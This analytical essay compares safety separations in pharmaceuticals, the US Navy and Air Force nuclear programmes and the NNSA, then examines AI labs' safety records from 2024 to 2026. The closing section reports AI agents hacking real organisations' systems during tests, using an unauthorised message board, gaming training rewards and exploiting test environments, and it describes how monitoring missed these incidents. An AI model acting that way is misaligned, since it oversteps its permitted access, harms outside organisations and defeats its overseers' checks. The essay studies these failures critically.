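Since the late 1970s, American rules have required companies to make, process and pack penicillin in separate facilities from other human medicines, with completely separate air-handling systems. If another medicine may have been exposed to penicillin anyway, the company must test it, and cannot sell it if the prescribed test detects any penicillin, even if the company argues that the trace is harmless.

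A separate facility can be a completely isolated section of a plant. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration advised companies to treat penicillin's chemical relatives, such as cephalosporins, in much the same way. Most medicines don't need separate facilities. A company can usually make two ordinary kinds of tablet on one machine if it cleans the machine in between and checks that any residue is below a safe limit. European rules revised in 2015 require dedicated facilities when a company can't adequately control the risk by other means, when scientists can't establish that the risk is controllable, or when chemists can't reliably measure the residue.

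Physical separation therefore works well against a hazard that spreads as a material and is harmful even in trace amounts. Inspectors can also test for the material, so they don't have to take the company's word. It is harder to say how many lives the rule has saved, since a doctor treating an allergic reaction will usually suspect the drug itself rather than a contaminant. Separation also does little to change workers' habits. The fuel plant at Tokaimura did its most dangerous work in a separate building, but the workers there still relied on a sense of safe quantities they had acquired elsewhere.

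### Separate approval for submarines

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress how the Navy thinks it happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests about 420 bad joints in the whole submarine.

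At least one joint probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

Within two months the Navy had created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure that a flooded one can get back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Before a new or overhauled submarine can operate freely, it has to go through these steps:

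1. Engineers mark on its drawings every part that keeps water out or helps it to recover from flooding.
2. Anyone who works on a marked part keeps signed records of the materials, the work and the tests.
3. The organisation that did the work and the Navy's supervisor there each state formally that it met the requirements. Auditors check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
4. The programme manager collects the documents, and two other offices review them. A senior official then hears any dissent and decides whether the submarine may begin sea trials.
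5. After the trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before lifting the remaining restrictions.

A part without its records doesn't count as certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later repairs a marked part must document the repair and restore the part to its certified condition. The Navy also inspects critical parts for wear at fixed intervals.

A second kind of audit examines organisations instead of submarines. Auditors visit shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and Navy headquarters to read their procedures and watch people work. They could therefore find that a shipyard's welders have stopped following its procedures, even if its paperwork is perfect.

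The programme lets the same workers do both strictly controlled and ordinary jobs. A welder might repair a hull pipe in the morning and a kitchen shelf in the afternoon, and is responsible for knowing which job falls under the stricter rules. The Navy separates decision-making powers instead. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements, and only its appointed specialists can approve a departure from them. A safety and quality office runs the audits. A manager who is behind schedule can therefore ask for an exception but can't grant one. The Columbia board later recommended this arrangement to NASA.

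The three offices are not completely independent, because they all belong to the same Navy command. For a new submarine, the head of the submarine-building programme also gives final approval. That official must first confirm that the reviewers agree and resolve any objections, so the protection depends on reviewers who are willing to object and a superior who doesn't pressure them into giving in.

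According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who had chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years. Scorpion was not certified, but its loss is only weak support for certification, because the evidence suggests that the programme would not have prevented it.

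The comparison with the years before 1963 also overstates the programme's effect, because 13 of the 16 losses came before 1945, when submarines were much more primitive. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three in about 18 years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1%. The Navy started the programme because it lost Thresher, so it is fairer to leave that loss out of the earlier rate. The chance then rises to about one in 15. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but submarine design and crew training also changed over those decades, so we can't credit certification with all of the improvement.

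Adherence to the rules also weakened over time. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office to check compliance more strictly. Its audits found discrepancies, and several certified parts failed, so the Navy's chief engineer sent a group of experienced people to review the programme at the sites where the work was done. They found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. This was about 20 years after the loss of Thresher, in a programme that had a single purpose and no ordinary product to distract people from it.

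The Navy concluded that safety offices need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. It also reminds its staff what the rules are for. At annual training, it plays them a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and tells them that people were dying as it happened.

### Separate careers inside the Navy

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear engines, separates people as well as decisions. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and led it for almost 34 years. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving the powers of his post, and Congress later made the order law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and holds senior positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy.

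In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman described the office to Congress in 2003, when he was its director and responsible for 103 reactors. The Navy was a mixed organisation, since about 40% of its major warships were nuclear-powered. The crews' missions were the Navy's ordinary business, but the captain of a nuclear ship also had to report routinely to Bowman on its propulsion plant. A captain who neglected the reactor to finish a mission would therefore have had to explain this to an admiral who was not in charge of the mission.

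Bowman personally interviewed and chose every officer who entered the programme, as Rickover had done. New engineers at headquarters spent two weeks at a working reactor and six months on a graduate-level course. Most had come straight from college, many stayed for their whole careers, and the senior managers had served for more than 25 years on average. An engineer who helped design a part might be in charge of it years later. Because able people can rise to the top within the programme, they don't need to leave hazardous work to get promoted.

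Naval Reactors doesn't exactly fit the model of an independent safety authority, though supporters of that model often cite it. Bowman was responsible for designing and supplying the reactors as well as for their safety, and he disliked the idea of a separate safety department that tries to impose itself on everyone else. A small group of safety analysts checked that the rest of the staff were not getting used to threats, but they reported to him too. When engineers faced a problem, they first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If none did, Naval Reactors asked for more time or money.

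That works only if someone will fund it. It also depends heavily on the director, since about 50 people reported directly to Bowman and staff who disagreed took their arguments to him. A careless director could do a lot of damage in an eight-year term.

Bowman said the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled 128 million miles without a reactor accident. He was describing his own office's record, but a serious accident would have been hard to hide in more than 150 foreign ports. The record leaves out other kinds of accident that a reactor can contribute to. Thresher's reactor shut down without a nuclear accident, but the loss of power helped to sink the submarine. People responsible for one hazard can therefore meet their own standard while the vessel as a whole becomes less safe.

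### Two remedies after Minot

After a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot in 2007, the Air Force had to choose which kinds of separation to adopt. The two panels that investigated agreed on several, including storing nuclear weapons apart from everything else and having B-52 squadrons take turns doing only nuclear work.

The Defense Science Board and a panel led by James Schlesinger disagreed about how to organise command of the Air Force's nuclear forces. The Board considered putting them all into one numbered air force, the level just below a major command, but decided that this would mean reorganising several commands at once and could delay simpler repairs. Schlesinger's panel, in its *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management* (2008), thought smaller changes would leave some of the main causes of the problems in place. It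 proposed one major command for missiles and bombers under a four-star general, with all the bombers in a numbered air force that did nothing else.

Under rotation, a squadron on nuclear duty gives the work its full attention, and its people don't have to build a career on nuclear weapons alone. But skills fade between turns. If four squadrons each took a year, a crew would spend three years away from nuclear work. A permanent nuclear squadron would stay in practice, but fewer people would understand its work, and its members would have fewer jobs to move to next.

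The Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009 and moved its missiles and nuclear bombers there. It did not give the command everything Schlesinger's panel had wanted. The commander was a three-star general, so the leaders of other commands outranked him. The command also started with too little money and too few people, according to *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), an article about the missile force. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) reports that missile officers continued to share a career field with space officers until 2013. For years, colleagues had told the missile officers, "If you're not in space, you're not in the race."

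### Cheating at Malmstrom

The missile wings should have benefited most from separation, because they did only nuclear work and now belonged to a command that put that work first. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. It had found out by accident, when investigators looking into illegal drugs discovered test answers on officers' phones.

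By early February the Air Force had implicated 92 of about 190 missile officers at the base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* (2014) reports that the Air Force suspected about 40 of the 92 of cheating and thought the rest had probably known and said nothing. Some of the airmen who spoke to Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, were very reluctant to report a colleague.

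James visited the missile bases and concluded that the problem was systemic. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores as the main or even the only basis for promotion, so officers regarded 95% as a failure. *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force* (Garamone, 2014) quotes her as saying that "the need for perfection has created a climate of undue stress and fear". The officers told her that the system punished minor mistakes severely and did little to reward good work. She also thought that the force no longer distinguished testing from training, where people should make mistakes and learn from them.

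The cheating probably didn't hide many gaps in the officers' knowledge. When the Air Force quickly retested about 500 missile officers, they averaged 95.5%, close to the usual score. But when everyone must score 100%, commanders can't use the test to see which officers need help, so the pursuit of perfect scores had spoiled a safety check even for honest officers.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument about rewards applies here even though the Air Force sold no ordinary product. The Air Force rewarded correct answers, which it could count, but it couldn't count honesty or willingness to admit mistakes. As at BP's refineries, the measured task was part of safety, so a lab that paid its safety staff by test results could have the same problem.

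The remedies after Minot may have made matters worse. Inside Defense reports that the Defense Science Board told the Air Force not to let inspectors act as teachers or mentors during an inspection. This makes inspectors more independent, but crews then need somewhere else to ask for help. A former missile wing commander told Lowther that the wings were already short of people when, after 2007, inspections became exceptionally difficult and the Air Force began to publish the results. Staff shortages led to mistakes, which led to more inspections and put more pressure on the remaining staff. Many officers told Lowther that this had helped to motivate the cheating. They had a reason to blame the system, but Lowther, who had served on the team that investigated them, seems to have found the explanation convincing.

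Separation may have contributed to this. Missile officers worked long, isolated shifts underground, waiting for an order that nobody wanted to come, and had no visible successes while the rest of the Air Force fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. But much of the neglect came from the larger organisation. Fujii-Takamoto, himself an Air Force officer, argues that the service sees itself as an organisation that flies and had neglected its missiles for nearly 25 years. Missile officers worked apart from the rest of the service but still depended on its leaders, who had other priorities, for money and promotion.

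The Air Force eventually had 98 cases. Its special investigators kept ten that involved classified material, and an internal investigation of the other 88 officers confirmed misconduct by 79. By February 2015, sixteen had lost pay and received a reprimand without a trial. Most of the others had received milder administrative action, one had left the service, and four were still waiting for a decision.

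Days after the Air Force gave its figure of 92, the Navy announced its own cheating case at a Naval Reactors training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors had allegedly shared answers to a written exam for reactor operators. The Navy first put the number involved at about 30. Representative Jackie Speier put it at 76 in a June 2015 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Update on Findings and Recommendations of the 2014 Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2016). So careful selection and long training did not prevent cheating either.

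A sailor reported the cheating to the command, and the Navy announced it the next day. That was better than at Malmstrom, where dozens of officers had apparently kept quiet. But one sailor's honesty doesn't prove that Naval Reactors had a more open culture, especially if dozens of other sailors were involved.

### What the 2014 reviews changed

Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, ordered two reviews of all American nuclear forces and announced the results in the Department of Defense's *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms*. The reviewers found too few staff, ageing buildings and "a culture of micro-management and over-inspection". They also found the department had carried out many recommendations from earlier reviews without checking whether they had worked.

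Hagel raised Global Strike Command to the four-star rank that Schlesinger's panel had requested six years earlier. The command gained about 1,100 posts, more than 700 of them in the missile force. The Air Force replaced the scored monthly tests with pass-or-fail tests, and then with an extra simulator session where crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. When Lowther returned to the missile bases after a year, he saw a striking improvement, but some experienced officers expected the money to disappear under the next leader.

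The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Review To Fix Nuclear Problems* is more sceptical. It argues that the 2008 reforms had already brought reorganisation, money and encouraging speeches without fixing the basic problem, in its view a Cold War force too large for its present mission. The Federation wants fewer nuclear weapons anyway, so it could be expected to recommend a smaller force. But it has a point that reorganising commands cannot make people feel their work matters if the country is unsure that it does.

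In another change, the Navy made production and oversight less separate by nominating Vice Admiral Terry Benedict to regulate its nuclear deterrent and report directly to the head of the Navy. Benedict also ran the office that designs and produces the Navy's submarine missiles, so he would be regulating some of his own work. As at Naval Reactors, the Navy was relying on one expert with wide powers instead of an outsider with no responsibility for production.

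### A half-separate agency

The United States tried a larger separation with the people who design and build its nuclear weapons. They worked for the Department of Energy, which also dealt with subjects such as oil policy and basic science. After an espionage scandal at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1999, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in March 2000. It was "semi-autonomous", meaning it stayed inside the department but had its own administrator and staff. In the rest of the department, only the energy secretary and deputy secretary were supposed to give its staff orders.

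In practice, the department's offices for safety, security and other matters kept issuing rules for the laboratories and checking their work. The NNSA had staff for many of the same subjects. Laboratory managers could get instructions from both and weren't always sure who had final authority. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium.

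In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress judged that the experiment had failed. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The panel described a costly system in which officials focused more on complying with rules than on managing risk. It wanted to put the agency back under the full control of the energy secretary and to make clear who was responsible for what. It didn't recommend more independence because it thought that would cut the weapons programme off from a cabinet member who could argue for it.

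Naval Reactors is also formally part of the NNSA, but its director has legal authority in both the departments he works for, runs his own laboratories and makes technical decisions himself. Although the rest of the NNSA had a separate name and staff, other offices could still interfere with its decisions. Partial separation may be worse than none, because it adds a second set of officials without removing the first.

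### Which separations held up

The four kinds of rule have the following records:

| What the rule separates | Case | Record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | Penicillin | Controls contamination, and a test can confirm it | Duplicate plant |
| Power to approve | Submarine certification | No certified submarine lost in 50 years, but standards slipped in the 1980s | Paperwork |
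| Staff and careers | Naval Reactors | No reactor accident by 2003, but senior sailors at a training site cheated | Heavy reliance on one director |
| Command and budget | Global Strike Command | Cheating within five years of its creation | Isolation and poor careers |
| Command and budget | NNSA | A panel judged its governance a failure | Duplicate officials |

The table is a little unfair to Global Strike Command, which is judged on misconduct while the two Navy programmes are judged mostly on accidents. No nuclear weapon went off by accident under Global Strike Command, and some of the Navy's reactor operators cheated as well. By the same standard, the Air Force and the Navy look less different. Both Navy programmes also had generous support for decades, and people study them because they succeeded.

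Even so, separate approval has the strongest record of the arrangements meant to control people's decisions. It worked when the specialists could refuse an exception and when they judged physical evidence that others could check. It also left hazardous and ordinary work in the same shipyard, so staff kept the experience and careers that a larger organisation offers. Separate staff did well where they had a path to the top and a leader with the power to ask for more time. A new command or agency helped much less when its parent still controlled the money, the promotions or the rules.

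Every kind of separation can turn into box-ticking, because a signature or a new organisation chart is easy to check. Yisroel Brumer, whose office tracked the reforms after 2014, told the House Armed Services Committee that changed instructions and delivered equipment were easy to verify, but a change in culture was much harder to measure. The submarine programme's decline in the 1980s did not show up in sinkings, but reviewers caught it by going to the shipyards and looking at the work.

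## What the record of AI labs shows, 2024 to 2026

No accident board investigates AI labs, so outsiders learn how the labs behave from leaks, resignations, the companies' own reviews and a few outside reviews done on terms the companies accepted. For each episode, it helps to ask whether the lab took less care with hazardous models than it had promised, whether anyone has documented product pressure as a cause, and what else could explain any lapse.

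### A promise of computing power and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

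If those accounts are right, OpenAI broke a clear promise about research on its most hazardous future models. Leike blamed products, so this is one of the best-documented cases for the view that selling ordinary products erodes safety culture. But the computing power his team lacked may have gone either to serving ChatGPT's customers or to training the next model, and a lab with no customers would also have wanted it for training.

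The reports of shortened testing are tied more directly to products. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the work.

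GPT-4o turned out not to be one of OpenAI's hazardous models, but staff had to test it to know that. A product deadline therefore shortened the step that decides which models count as hazardous. Fewer days of testing don't always mean less testing, since labs now automate more of it. Rivalry between labs could also have determined the dates, and it would hurry even a lab that sold very little.

### Two changes in February 2026

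In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose six or seven members explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new post of chief futurist. The team did not test or guard hazardous models, so disbanding it is weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI handled those models.

Anthropic made a more important change that month when it withdrew its pledge to pause. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. After the change, Anthropic would no longer break a commitment by continuing where it had once promised to pause. Nobody has published evidence that its growing revenue influenced the decision.

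### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had several chances to notice the problem. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

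| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage | Security staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed |
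| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert went off | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's own agents |

Someone at OpenAI had the important facts by late May, and on-call staff had them in June, but the people in charge of the July response did not. OpenAI admits it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. At the CDC, news of the contaminated flu sample took almost seven weeks to reach senior leaders.

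The hacking tests also had weaker protection than ChatGPT. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. That did not justify running the tests without the automatic monitors that OpenAI already used on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, since OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for.

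OpenAI later found that a model could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Defenders of mixed labs can argue from this finding that selling ChatGPT made OpenAI build good safeguards, which it could have used everywhere. Critics can argue that OpenAI protected the work its customers would see and neglected more dangerous work that they wouldn't.

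It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its published promises. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The larger fault was that the framework allowed OpenAI to test a model without most of the safeguards, even though it considered the model too hazardous to sell without them.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that on-call staff should pause the work after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. The Columbia board wanted NASA to make much the same change. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules will be stronger if those people don't answer to the researchers who want the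 results.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI's account does not connect the missed warnings with a product launch, but this is less reassuring because no outsider was free to look for such a connection. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three investigators studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they did not examine whether managers were in a hurry.

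OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They say they worried that a report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions.

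The Columbia accident investigators could examine budgets, launch dates and the careers of safety staff. Without that access, they would probably have learned very little about schedule pressure, though they would still have learned a lot about the foam that struck the shuttle.

METR wants labs to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, the main questions would be what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how its training and use produced them. Investigators could answer both questions and still overlook the effect of a manager's deadline, unless they also interviewed staff about their schedules.

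OpenAI's openness about one incident also doesn't show that it reports them all. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had failed to disclose.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a Claude model gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

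Anthropic acknowledges that the two companies could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly. The earliest incident happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Two of the three organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, which could easily miss something as rare as the six bad runs. A hypothetical random sample of 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance. A computer can check every record, and Anthropic ran such a check once it had a reason to look.

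SecurityWeek reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, in a batch of records that its first search had missed. It found the batch while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic has given METR wide access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR agreed, though it thought several steps were weak and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

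Defenders of mixed labs value this kind of evidence because only a released product can supply it. But an early version of the same model had already broken into a real company's system, and nobody knew. The break-in might not have changed METR's conclusion, since it was far from a catastrophe. But it shows that a lack of known incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone has looked for them.

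Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient beliefs, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

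All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests that the same contractor had built. Two other lapses at Anthropic involved outsiders. The company ran contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for almost a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* covers the company's April 2026 investigation of a report that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos through a system for outside vendors. Mythos was then restricted to about 40 large technology firms.

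Contractors can leave gaps because each company may assume that the other has made a check. The US Air Force lost track of missile parts when a careful unit sent them to a shared warehouse. Anthropic uses contractors to test its models, but this is hard to blame on its ordinary products. It hires them partly to get independent assessments, which a lab that made only hazardous models would also need.

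### Haste in research or spillover from products

These break-ins happened while labs were training or testing hazardous models, and none began with an ordinary customer using a finished product. They are consistent with both haste in research and spillover from products.

The clearest evidence of hurry is in Anthropic's August review. By spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Some were faulty and rewarded models for cheating. An automatic system flagged suspect tasks for human review, but reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the break-ins. It doesn't explain why it was creating tasks so fast. Customer demand for better models could be the reason, but so could rivalry with OpenAI or the researchers' own ambition.

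OpenAI had a similar problem. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and that some received rewards for it. OpenAI also gave its agents 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises they discussed with each other during the attack. Researchers in a hurry may not want to take the time to check whether an exercise has a solution.

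Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems", a reason unrelated to sales. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. As that ratio rises, people have less time to watch each agent, whether or not the lab has customers.

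A hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI products, also went wrong. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so it did not make the same mistake as Anthropic and Irregular. But the case shows that an organisation can lose control of a test even without a product deadline.

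There is better evidence that habits carried over from weaker models. Anthropic began these hacking tests in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a set of 40 exercises. It writes that a test may seem low-risk because its targets are all fictional. Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. This was less risky when a model could do little damage if the configuration was wrong. By 2026 the models were much more capable, but many of the precautions had not improved to match.

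This resembles the case of the CDC scientist who used a method for killing *Brucella* on anthrax. Since Sonnet 3.7 was an ordinary model, the incident counts as spillover from the lower-hazard line. But separating products from research would not have prevented it, because every lab builds weaker models before stronger ones, even if it never sells the weaker ones.

The simplest explanation is that the models became more dangerous faster than the labs became more careful. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, a lab could take more care every year and still have more incidents, which fits David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI.

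### Work that the labs gave up for safety

The labs have also delayed or abandoned valuable work. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems and repaired those before using them again.

That same month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

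About three months before the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic moved engineers from products to protecting its models and systems. This is strong evidence against the view that selling ordinary products weakens care, and a lab with no products would not have had these engineers to move. The evidence is limited, though, because paying customers also want reliability, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150 engineers worked on it. Anthropic also overlooked tests run by outsiders in this effort, and the break-ins were happening in those tests.

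Most of the other pauses came after the incidents. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused its riskier trial-and-error training. OpenAI paused that kind of training for its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says this came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to its later post on Astra, it restarted the large run on 28 August. Within a week of the restart, it began releasing Astra, its first Critical model.

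In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. This was the clearest case of a lab giving up a launch, because the model was due for public release and the company had already faced a summer of delays. Anthropic later postponed training its next model until January 2027.

Two labs with fast-growing sales have now given up launches and training time, which counts against the strongest form of the view that selling ordinary products steadily weakens safety culture. But the pauses may have other causes. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had told it to preserve documents, Axios reports. A company under investigation has good reasons to be careful for a while. NASA stopped flying after each of its shuttle accidents, but the pressure to launch came back within a few years.

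In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) argues that commercial interest itself pushes labs to slow down, because "safety is the product". He thinks OpenAI knows it won't last long if it sells unreliable software. This is a good argument about failures that customers notice, but it is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, which, according to OpenAI, did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products. A lab could keep its customers happy for years while putting other people at risk.

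### Scores for risk culture

Several groups grade the labs' safety policies, and one specifically examines risk culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on risk culture.

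These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company can score well on wording alone. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, had the highest score for risk culture, 75%, because its framework describes making risk part of engineers' daily work and holding regular safety drills. xAI scored 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI, but it scored only 5% for its measures to reduce risk. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document it had promised in its framework.

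The opposite error is possible too, since a careful company may write little down. The scores are also somewhat out of date, because they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company withdrew its pledge to pause. The graders disclose that their group, SaferAI, helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

The scores are more useful for showing what the labs have not promised. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves the training and release of models, but it is unclear whether this officer is supposed to make the company's decisions or challenge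 them.

People who think authority matters more than the product mix would see this as the main weakness in the labs' policies. Nuclear and aviation companies use posts like the Responsible Scaling Officer to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. But a framework can't show whether that officer has ever refused a release, or what happened afterwards.

### What employees told Axios in November

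Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

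This evidence comes from more than one person, and some of them have more to lose by speaking than someone who has already resigned. It is also anonymous, and nobody knows how many colleagues would disagree. The fear about profits is mostly about what executives might do next. It shows that some staff don't trust their leaders to put safety first, which is a poor sign for safety climate, but it includes no specific case of anyone shortening a test or ignoring a warning for revenue.

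OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when doing so cost money. It pointed to the delay in training a recent model. Neither company directly answered the charge that its executives were out of touch.

The labs are discussing a proposal to keep their strongest models for internal use and sell only what those models help to make. This would remove the pressure to release a particular model, but a lab would still want to use it quickly. OpenAI had no plans to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

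Commercial pressure on Anthropic may now be easier to observe. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that the company's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day Mills's report appeared. Keeping to its delays while its share price is falling would be better evidence of Anthropic's care than a pause when money was plentiful.

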